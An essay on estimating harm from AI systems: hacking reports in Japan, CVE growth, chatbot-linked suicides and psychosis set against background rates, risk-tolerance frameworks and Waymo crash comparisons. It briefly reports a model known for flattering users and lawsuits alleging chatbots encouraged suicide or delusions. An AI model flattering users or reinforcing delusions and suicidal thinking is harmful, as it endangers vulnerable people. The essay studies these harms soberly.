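In October 2026, reports of hacking in Japan rose far too fast for ordinary business growth to explain. The figures come from the Personal Information Protection Commission, which requires companies to report a leak of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the counts for spring and October, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives the count for September.

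| 2026 | Reports of unauthorised access | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 52 |

The number of companies in Japan did not grow fivefold between September and October, so reports per company must have risen about fivefold. The duty to report already applied in September. The commission's totals are too low because they leave out financial and telecommunications firms, but this is true of every month, so it has little effect on the comparison between months.

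But one attack can produce many reports. If hackers break into a cloud provider, each of its customers may have to report a breach. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) covers a private survey that found a surge in breaches through outsourced services, such as email-sending platforms. In an invented example, if 500 of October's 830 reports came from five attacks on shared providers, there were 335 separate attacks, or 21 a day. That would still be twice September's rate if every September report came from a separate attack.

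Publicity could also have raised the number of October reports. A company that reads about its competitors' breaches may check its own systems and find a break-in from months earlier, which then counts as an October report. Publicity probably has less effect on reports of the largest breaches, which are harder to overlook. Of the six breaches reported since April that each affected more than 10 million people, four were reported in October. That supports a real increase, although with so few cases a single provider could account for several of them. The headline total of 260 million people is less useful because it counts many people more than once.

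*Double Trouble* says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but gives no number. The commission's data cannot show how many attackers used AI, how many attacks they attempted or how many failed. The reports are good evidence that Japanese companies had a much worse October than September, but a regulator would need data on the attackers' activity to turn them into a rate of harm per use of an AI model.

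### Recorded software flaws

Publicly disclosed software flaws get a number, called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck had already counted more than 100,000.

Most of these flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, so the doubling mainly reflects how hard people are looking. AI tools that search for flaws are the main cause, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Mozilla used such tools to find and fix 271 bugs for one release of its Firefox browser, which makes the browser safer but adds to the year's discoveries. Some of the increase comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding old flaws to the records. A dip in the count often means that staff were on holiday or ill, according to the same article.

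The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4% during 2026, but the number they exploit has grown because the total number of flaws has grown. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of the year, or about 80 a month. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck's total for the year had reached 1,363 by mid-November. If the firm counted both in the same way, it found about 190 a month after June.

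VulnCheck gets the 1.4% by dividing the flaws first known to be exploited in a period, whatever their age, by the flaws published in that period. This differs from the share of new flaws that attackers go on to exploit, because older flaws are in the numerator but not the denominator. In the first half of 2026, 148 of the 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* gives a share of 1% for 2025, but counts only flaws published that year. The apparent increase from 1% to 1.4% comes from the different definitions. On VulnCheck's measure, the share fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4%.

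Zero Day Clock, a website that counts both published and exploited software flaws, deliberately does not divide the exploited count by the published one. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the count of published flaws but not of exploited ones. The exploited share could therefore fall even if attackers were just as active as before.

A better comparison gives each group of flaws the same amount of time after publication. Attackers often exploit a flaw months after it is published, so a flaw from June has had less time to appear in the figures than one from January. VulnCheck counted the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication and found about 200 in the first half of 2026, close to the 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. This suggests that the large increase in new flaws had not yet led attackers to exploit more flaws soon after publication.

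Google's figures cover two more months and are less encouraging. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, reports that 141 flaws were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by about two thirds. Google and VulnCheck use different definitions, but exploitation may also have accelerated over the summer.

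Neither count shows how much of the change is due to AI. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) cites VulnCheck's view that researchers found most of the year's flaws with AI's help. But in the two datasets VulnCheck combined for its mid-year report, only 1,061 flaws were credited to AI, so the claim of "most" rests on expert judgement.

Attackers had exploited 14 of those 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%, and VulnCheck concludes that AI-found flaws don't seem more likely to be exploited than others. With only 14 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Many of the flaws were also new, so attackers may not have tried to exploit them yet.

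## Estimating how much harm the model caused

A company could measure distress among its users perfectly and still not know how much of it the chatbot caused. When OpenAI published its figures on users in crisis, it acknowledged that emotional distress is "universally present in human societies". Platformer cites a survey finding that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. A chatbot popular with young adults would therefore have many suicidal users even if it had no effect on any of them.

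Talking to the chatbot may also have helped some of those users. A count of users in distress includes people the chatbot pushed into a crisis, people it persuaded to call a doctor, and people it didn't affect. Estimating the harm a product caused means comparing what happened to its users with what would have happened to them without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers usually estimate it from a background rate, which is how often the outcome occurs among similar people who don't use the product.

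### Observed and expected cases

Vaccine researchers call this observed-to-expected analysis. They count the cases that occurred after vaccination and compare them with

expected cases = people exposed × background rate × time at risk

In 2021, American doctors began reporting myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people who had received an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19. *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Updates* (Shimabukuro, 2021) presented CDC's early comparison of reported and expected cases in the month after a second dose. The cases included pericarditis, an inflammation of the tissue around the heart. The expected numbers imply a background rate of 1 to 10 cases per 100,000 people a year. For ages 18 to 24, the upper expected number is 9.8 million doses × 10 in 100,000 × 31/365 of a year, or 83 cases.

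| Age | Second doses | Expected cases | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–17 | 2.3 million | 2–19 | 79 |
| 18–24 | 9.8 million | 8–83 | 196 |
| 25–39 | 26.8 million | 23–228 | 124 |
| 40–49 | 19.6 million | 17–166 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 37.0 million | 31–314 | 39 |
| 65 and over | 42.1 million | 36–358 | 26 |
| Everyone, including ages 12–15 and age unknown | 137.7 million | 117–1,169 | 528 |

Among 16- and 17-year-olds, reports were at least four times the expected number. Across all ages, the 528 reports were well within the expected range, so an analyst with only the total would have seen nothing unusual. Similarly, CDC's active surveillance of health records found myocarditis about as often in the three weeks after vaccination as in the comparison group (a ratio of 0.94) when all ages were combined. The increase appeared only among people aged 16 to 39, who had 16 cases per million second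 doses and about 3 per million first doses.

In the oldest group, doctors reported fewer cases than the lowest expected number, probably because many cases went unreported rather than because the vaccine protected older people's hearts that well. A count above the expected number is therefore fairly strong evidence of a problem, but a count below it is weak evidence of safety.

The background rate can also be wrong. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested comparisons with background rates on outcomes that the vaccines studied do not cause. Depending on the method, 20% to 100% of these outcomes produced a false alarm, although the comparisons rarely missed effects that the researchers had added to the data. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

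In *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025) describe a regulator that asked a manufacturer to include sepsis in its search for a rare inflammatory syndrome that can follow COVID-19. This made the comparison of observed with expected cases meaningless, because the syndrome affects about 0.5 to 2 children per 100,000 a year, while sepsis affects 300 to 600 adults per 100,000. Serradell and colleagues, who work for vaccine manufacturers, found that these analyses had not been the first to detect any real safety concern during the pandemic and were more useful for examining concerns already raised. Counts of "AI psychosis" could run into the same problem, because people use the term for anything from an odd theory about physics to a severe psychotic episode.

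### Suicides among chatbot users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the World Health Organization's global suicide rate for 2021 as 8.9 per 100,000 people a year. If OpenAI's users die by suicide at that rate, and its products have no effect on them, the expected number is

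1.2 billion × 8.9 in 100,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 2,050 deaths a week

If the products raised the rate by 1%, there would be about 20 more deaths a week. Even if OpenAI learned of every death, it could not detect this increase from a single week's count, because the count would vary by about 45 from week to week through chance alone.

A full year of data would largely solve the problem of chance. The 1% increase would add about 1,070 deaths to an expected 106,800, and random variation would be only about 330. But rounding the background rate from 8.9 to 9.0 changes the expected number by 1,200, more than the whole effect. Nobody knows the true rate that precisely. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, about 61% of the world's suicides occur in countries where WHO has to estimate the number with models, and officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined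 intent.

The calculation also assumes that OpenAI's users have the same mix of ages, sexes and countries as the population used for the global rate of 8.9. They surely don't, since small children count towards that rate but rarely use chatbots. The table's regional rates come from Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025), the rates for the EU and Lithuania from Euronews' *World Suicide Prevention Day* (2026), and the rates for men and women from IASP.

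| If all users had the suicide rate of | Rate per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a week |
|---|---|---|
| The Eastern Mediterranean | 4.0 | 920 |
| Women worldwide | 5.6 | 1,290 |
| The world | 8.9 | 2,050 |
| The European Union (2023) | 10.4 | 2,400 |
| Africa | 11.5 | 2,650 |
| Men worldwide | 12.3 | 2,840 |
| Lithuania (2023) | 18.8 | 4,340 |

If the share of men among users rose from 50% to 60%, the expected number would rise by about 7%, far more than the 1% effect.

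Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar estimate in an interview in September 2025. He reckoned that about 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide and that, if 10% of them used ChatGPT, about 1,500 a week might have talked to it and still killed themselves (Fortune, 2025). "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. This is a reasonable estimate of how many users die by suicide, though WHO's annual total would give slightly under 1,400 a week. It does not show how many of them had mentioned suicide to ChatGPT, or how many would have lived if ChatGPT had replied differently. It also leaves out anyone who is alive because of a conversation with ChatGPT.

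National suicide trends don't establish how much harm chatbots caused either. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) shows that American suicides peaked in 2022, fell until 2024, and then rose by nearly 250 in 2025. Chatbot use grew during both the fall and the rise, so neither is good evidence of whether chatbots prevent or cause suicides. Firearm suicides reached their highest level in 2025 while suicides by other means kept falling, so any effect of chatbots would be mixed with changes that probably have little to do with them.

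The myocarditis figures suggest looking at smaller groups. Suppose the extra 20 deaths a week all occurred in one group, such as people with a particular illness who use the chatbot for hours every night. If that group otherwise accounted for 1% of user suicides, its suicides would double, from about 20 a week to 40. That increase would be much easier to detect, provided someone knew which group to examine and could find out who had died.

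### Estimates of chatbot-related psychosis

The earliest attempt at a population estimate for psychosis seems to be a 2025 survey that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, reported in *In Search Of AI Psychosis* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, and got 4,156 responses. He assumed that each respondent could answer for 150 people (100 friends and 50 relatives and co-workers), or 623,400 people in total. Respondents reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000 people, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year.

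Most of these people had not gone from good health to psychosis. Alexander could classify 66 of the descriptions:

| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Psychotic illness before using the AI | 19 |
| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use | 19 |
| Strange ideas, but not clearly psychotic | 16 |
| Psychotic, with no known risk factor | 6 |
| Not really psychosis, such as a romance with a chatbot | 6 |

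He therefore put the strict rate, for new psychosis in people without risk factors, at about 1 in 100,000 a year.

To test the method, he also asked respondents how many people close to them were identical twins or named Michael. The answers matched the true rates well (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels). That supports his guess of 150 people per respondent, but respondents are less likely to know about a friend's delusion than a friend's name, because people often hide delusions. If respondents would notice psychosis in only 50 of the 150, the broad rate would be about 1 in 2,700. The denominator also includes people who never use chatbots, so the rate among users would be higher still.

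The survey does not compare its cases with the number expected without AI. If 30 people in 100,000 develop psychosis for the first time each year (a round number assumed for illustration), about 190 of the 623,400 would have become psychotic in a year without AI. Many of them would have been using chatbots anyway, and some would have talked to one about their delusions. The six people in the strict category could all be coincidences of this kind. But a chatbot may also have contributed to other cases that friends blamed on stress or drugs. Alexander offers his figure only as an order of magnitude, which seems appropriate.

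A Danish study used medical records instead of friends' impressions. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital, and two colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, they looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of these patients. The most common problem was worsening delusions, in eleven cases. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or questions about self-injury, and five involved eating disorders.

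Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis and mania by coincidence. This is probably too low as a rate of harm among psychiatric patients, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and many patients may not have used them. Dividing by the 126 patients gives 30%, which is probably too high, because doctors have more reason to record chatbot use that caused harm than use that did not. Harmful cases became more frequent in the notes over time, but Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase. He believes the study found only a small fraction of cases.

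A newer American study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. It found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI, and raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm. The remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded conversations with it. People with psychosis can build delusions around a technology they have only heard of. The study doesn't report how many of the hospital's patients used chatbots, so it gives no rate of harm per user.

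Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other groups. That might mean that chatbots can help trigger the illness, or only that people in a first episode are younger and use chatbots more. The raters most often judged that the AI had amplified an existing problem. The researchers also note that most cases came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. But most cases would probably fall in that period even if GPT-4o was no worse than its predecessor, because it covers more than half of the study and chatbot use was growing quickly.

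People prone to psychosis may also use chatbots more than other people do. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* surveyed young American adults in 2026. According to The Savvy Gamer's *Is AI Causing Psychosis?*, those at higher risk were more likely to use AI several times a day or for more than half an hour. Heavy users would then have more psychosis than light users even if chatbots were harmless.

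The background rate may also be rising. HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* covers research in which people born in 2000–2004 were about twice as likely to be diagnosed with a psychotic disorder by age 20 as those born in 1975–1979. Many of the younger group turned 20 before ChatGPT existed. An analyst who used an older background rate would blame chatbots for an increase that began without them.

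### Studies that could identify a cause

A staggered release would provide a better comparison. Suppose a company gives a new, warmer model to half of its countries in March and to the rest in June. By May, hospital admissions for mania have risen from 10 to 12 per 100,000 users in the early countries and from 10 to 11 in the late ones. If admissions in the early countries would otherwise have risen by 1 as well, the new model accounts for the other 1. A jump in the late countries after June would be further evidence that the model causes admissions. Companies often release a model everywhere at once, which leaves only a comparison of before and after.

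Randomising individual users is more reliable, because two large random groups should be alike in everything except the version they get, but it takes a very large number of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in suicides, a study would need about 400 deaths in each group. At the global suicide rate, that means following about 4.4 million users per group for a year. Detecting a 1% difference would take about 1.8 billion users per group, which is more than OpenAI has.

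More common outcomes are far easier to study. Anthropic found signs that users had adopted false beliefs or acted on them in 0.048% of conversations. At that rate, detecting a 20% difference would take about 800,000 conversations per group, or somewhat more if the same users appear repeatedly. A large company has that many in a day. It would be wrong for the company to give people a version it believes is more dangerous, but it could randomise the order in which users receive a new safeguard. This experiment would compare two versions of a chatbot, so it could show that the new one is safer, but not whether either is better than no chatbot.

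Studying deaths and hospital admissions requires linked health records. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study* used such records for 23 million residents of four countries and found 213 cases of myocarditis in the 28 days after a second mRNA dose, 135 of them in the first week. If the vaccine had no effect, only about a quarter of the cases, or 53, should have fallen in that week.

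An injection happens on a particular day, but someone who talks to ChatGPT every day is always within a day of exposure, so the timing of an illness is little evidence of whether the chatbot caused it. Researchers could instead compare weeks of heavy and light use by the same person, with that person's consent. This would rule out fixed differences between people, such as a family history of schizophrenia, as an explanation.

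Chatbot use and mania may be linked partly because the illness leads to the chatbot use. Alexander points out that sleeplessness is both a symptom and a cause of mania. Someone becoming manic may stay up all night talking to a chatbot because they can't sleep, and the conversation may then keep them awake and make the mania worse. Timestamped chat logs might show whether the late nights or the strange ideas came first, which medical records alone rarely show.

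Independent researchers should probably run these studies. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* recounts a warning from Steven Adler, who used to lead safety research projects at OpenAI, that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good. A company that ran ten comparisons and published only the three most flattering would mislead the public even if it had done each one correctly.

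### Benefits, harms and individual cases

Even a perfect experiment would measure only the net effect. If a chatbot led to 40 suicides a week and prevented 40 others, the suicide rate among its users would match the background rate.

With the mRNA vaccines, regulators could estimate both the harm caused and the harm prevented. *Use of mRNA COVID-19 Vaccine After Reports of Myocarditis Among Vaccine Recipients* (Gargano, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimated the effect of a million second doses in males aged 12 to 29. Over 120 days, the doses would prevent about 560 hospital stays and six deaths from COVID-19, and would be followed by 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis. Hospitals admitted nearly all of the confirmed myocarditis patients under 30, but none of those with a known outcome had died. In men aged 30 and over, the same number of doses would prevent about 4,600 hospital stays and be followed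 by three or four cases of myocarditis. CDC's advisers concluded that the benefits clearly outweighed the risk in every age group, although the margin was much smaller for young men.

No comparable figures exist for chatbots, although *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys that put the share of people who use them for mental health at roughly 25% to 50%. The Danish researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. One can't simply subtract these from the 38 who may have come to harm, because relieving one person's loneliness, though valuable, doesn't make up for a psychotic episode in someone else.

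The families of people who died have a stronger objection to the whole approach. PolitiFact describes a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, who call the chatbot his "suicide coach". Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 on seven lawsuits accusing ChatGPT of driving people to suicide or delusions. Showing that suicide is no more common among ChatGPT's users than among other people would be no defence against any of these lawsuits, because preventing some deaths does not remove responsibility for negligently causing others.

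Judging whether a chatbot's replies contributed to one person's death takes a case review, in which someone reads the conversations and medical history. A population rate isn't suited to that, so the objection to using it that way is a good one. A rate is needed to estimate how many such deaths there are, or whether a new model would lead to fewer.

The two kinds of evidence can still inform each other. If chatbots raised suicides among their users by 1% and prevented none, they would be responsible for about 1 in 100 of those suicides, so chatbot use alone would be a poor reason to blame the chatbot for a particular death. A transcript in which it encouraged the person would be a much better reason. By contrast, the Nordic study found that myocarditis was 12.5 times as common as usual among men aged 16 to 24 in the week after a second dose of one vaccine. At that ratio, the vaccine caused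 about 92% of the cases in that week, so a doctor could reasonably blame it from the timing alone.

Case reviews have their own weaknesses. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. The doctors knew their patient well, but they could not know what would have happened without the chatbot. Reviewers tend to see only the cases that ended badly. They could partly correct for this by also reading the conversations of users who were in similar distress and survived, without being told which users survived. If the chatbot had encouraged the survivors just as often, its replies would be weaker evidence that it caused the deaths, but even then no company should allow such replies.

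## What rate of harm is tolerable

In October 2025, OpenAI published figures on users in distress and called conversations that suggest psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". Jason Nagata, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, who studies young adults' use of technology, objected that 0.07% of hundreds of millions of users "actually can be quite a few people". According to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025), OpenAI conceded that even a small percentage is a meaningful number of users.

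Both descriptions fit the same figure, since 560,000 people a week were only about 1 in 1,400 of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI was talking about how likely any one user is to be affected, and Nagata about the total burden, which matters more to a health service. The same disagreement would arise over a true harm rate.

### Britain's three bands of risk

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a well-known method for deciding which risks to tolerate. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) divides them into three bands.

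| Band | One person's risk of death in a year | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Make the activity safer or stop it, whatever its benefits, except in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonable precaution is available |

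In the middle band, a company has to keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For such calculations, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001. If a safeguard costs £10 million a year and prevents 20 deaths a year, it costs £500,000 per death prevented, so the company should adopt it. If it prevented only one death every ten years, the company could probably refuse.

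The upper limits come from HSE's work on nuclear power. HSE describes the figures as guidelines and has said that other industries need not have precisely the same limits. The limits rarely affect decisions, because the risks in most industries are well below them. Even in British farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing), the risk of death at work in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 13,000. HSE (2025) is republishing the framework online and does not intend to change its principles.

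### One death per million users a week

Suppose a chatbot causes one death per million users each week. The rate is invented, since nobody knows the real one. With 1.2 billion weekly users, and assuming they are the same people all year,

deaths a year = 1,200 × 52 = 62,400

individual risk = 62,400 ÷ 1.2 billion = 5.2 in 100,000, or about 1 in 19,000

This is roughly half the limit for the public, so it falls in the tolerable band. Yet few people would tolerate a product that killed 62,400 people a year. Even the bottom of the band, a risk of 1 in a million, would mean 1,200 deaths a year. HSE developed its figures for a much smaller population. In the late 1990s, the British public's yearly risk of dying from the use of gas was about 1 in 1.5 million, or around 38 deaths in a country of 57 million. The same individual risk among 1.2 billion users would mean about 800 deaths a year.

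A company could not use the framework to defend the 62,400 deaths, because a risk in the middle band is tolerable only if the company has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. A safeguard that prevented 1% of the deaths would save 624 lives a year, so HSE's 2001 value would justify spending at least £624 million a year on it. For a company whose chatbot had a million users and the same death rate, the figure would be £520,000. Software costs about the same to write for either company, so the larger one would have to adopt many safeguards that the smaller one could reasonably decline.

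The average can also hide an unacceptable risk to some users. If all 62,400 deaths were among 1% of users, such as those already seriously ill, that group's risk would be 1 in 192 a year, more than 50 times the limit for the public. HSE dealt with a less extreme case in gas safety. The average risk was below 1 in a million, but some landlords skipped safety checks and put their tenants, often young people, in much greater danger. HSE enforced the rules firmly despite the low average.

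HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Regulators in other industries also set such "societal" limits, but these usually concern deaths in a single event. The chatbot's victims would die one at a time, in different countries, so neither the individual nor the societal limit would cover the total number of deaths.

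A cap on total deaths would penalise a product for being popular. Two chatbots with 600 million users each could both stay under the cap, while a single chatbot with 1.2 billion users and the same death rate exceeded it. Requiring more safeguards as the number of users grows seems better, because it also accounts for total deaths but gives a company no reason to split its product in two.

### Fixed limits for AI

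The case for a fixed limit is that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, however much other people benefit from the activity. HSE notes the objection that regulators who apply such limits often assume the worst case, and so overestimate the risk, alarm the public and impose precautions that cost far more than they are worth.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider whether fixed limits would work for the most advanced models. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might be that releasing a model must not add more than a stated number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. They see an advantage in choosing the limit before estimating the risk, because a company that already has the estimate and wants to release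 the model can easily persuade itself that the risk is acceptable.

But a company can also persuade itself that the estimate should be lower. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different parts of the estimate to different assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much a model helps someone acquire the agent and another how much it helps them release it, so that no single assessor controls the result. This would make the estimate harder to manipulate, but it would not fix the main weakness, which is that there are few past incidents to base it on. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI but not determine them.

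There is also no obvious number to choose. Most regulators seem to have copied theirs from other industries or countries. Many have settled on 1 in a million a year for individual deaths, but for accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

The limit also depends on how many kinds of harm it covers. US regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers during a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI company set the same limit for each of 20 kinds of harm, it could meet every one while its total risk was nearly 20 times that limit.

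In the European Union, companies currently choose their own limits. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to specifying criteria for acceptable "systemic risk" and using them to decide whether to proceed with a model (Code text as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu). This requires a company to commit to a standard, but the company has an interest in choosing a lenient one. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set such limits.

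### No worse than a human driver

A different standard is that an AI should do no worse than whatever it replaces. Driverless cars offer the best data for this. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58.

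Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo that travels 100 miles before another car hits it has done as well as the two people, but comparing its one crash per 100 miles with their one per 200 would make it look twice as dangerous.

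Waymo then adjusts the human rate for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury, but US regulators estimate that the police never hear of 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so there are about 100 for every 68 in the records. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The 32% is a national estimate that may not fit every city, but Waymo's result doesn't depend on it much.

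The last adjustment is for where the cars drive. In an invented example, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, so they average 3. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the centre, a fair benchmark is 5, the rate human drivers would have if they split their driving the same way.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, took the opposite approach to unreported crashes. Its study of Waymo, *Rise of the machines*, removes Waymo's minor crashes and leaves the human figures unchanged. Researchers read the description of each incident and kept it only if a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. On that basis, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes per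 mile than human drivers.

That figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, so allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Carrier Management (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. IIHS found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. IIHS relied on Waymo for the mileage, but the close agreement makes it unlikely that Waymo's result is due to its choice of adjustments.

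### What the comparison leaves out

Some critics think the average human driver is the wrong standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls it a "way too low" bar in a headline. Waymo agrees that a comparison with sober drivers would be valuable, but says it is hard to make because nobody knows how many miles impaired people drive. By contrast, Jonathan Adkins, who leads an association of state highway safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

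Adkins has a good argument for allowing the cars on the road, because waiting for a perfect one would leave more dangerous drivers on the road in the meantime. The argument is weaker as a reason not to demand improvements. If Waymo could cheaply prevent half of its remaining injury crashes, it should do so, even though drunk drivers have a worse record.

Another objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists this among the limits of the IIHS study. Waymo answers that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% less common. The comparison is less informative about deaths, because Waymo hasn't driven far enough to calculate a meaningful separate fatality rate. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are generally higher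 late at night.

The most important omission is freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 and another incident on Highway 280 involved highway patrol vehicles. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the problem had continued despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's attempts to fix it after similar incidents in May. The department called the problem an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, although the order covered only California.

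None of this could affect the 82% figure, because it covers only surface streets. Entering a work zone without hitting anything would not count as a crash on any road. The regulator could therefore accept that Waymo is much safer per mile than human drivers and still refuse to let it drive on freeways until it reliably stays away from road workers.

A lower crash rate per mile reduces total crashes only if enough robotaxi rides replace human driving. Someone who takes a Waymo instead of a train adds to the traffic. At Waymo's published rates, total injury crashes fall if at least 18% of its miles, including those it drives empty, replace human driving. A taxi service seems very likely to meet that threshold.

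It is much harder to say what a chatbot replaces. A suicidal person who writes to ChatGPT might otherwise have called a crisis line, searched the web or spoken to nobody. The same reply could be worse than a trained counsellor's but much better than none. Nagata himself pointed out that AI can broaden access to mental health support.

Companies could also choose a convenient baseline. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline for a new model should include the risks from competitors' models. If it does, every company can argue that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because the others are about to release one just as dangerous.

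### Weighing harms against benefits

Under a net-benefit standard, a risk is tolerable if the good a product does outweighs the harm. HSE's example is electricity, which kills about one person in a million each year but saves many more through heating, lighting and life-support machines. Google similarly said in its 2018 AI principles that where there was a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks.

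Somebody has to measure the benefits, which is difficult for a product with as many uses as a chatbot. Shipping regulators have estimated them from companies' revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. Using revenue can also mean counting harm as a benefit, since a user who is unhealthily attached to a chatbot may pay for it every month.

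HSE mainly objects that the standard sets no upper limit on the risk to any one person. This is a particular problem for chatbots because the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. A COVID-19 vaccine protected the same young men it put at risk of myocarditis. But if a chatbot saves programmers a billion hours and contributes to the suicides of a hundred teenagers, those teenagers don't benefit from the time saved. A net-benefit test is much more convincing when a company applies it separately to each group of users, so that large gains for programmers can't offset harm to teenagers.

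### Children and severity

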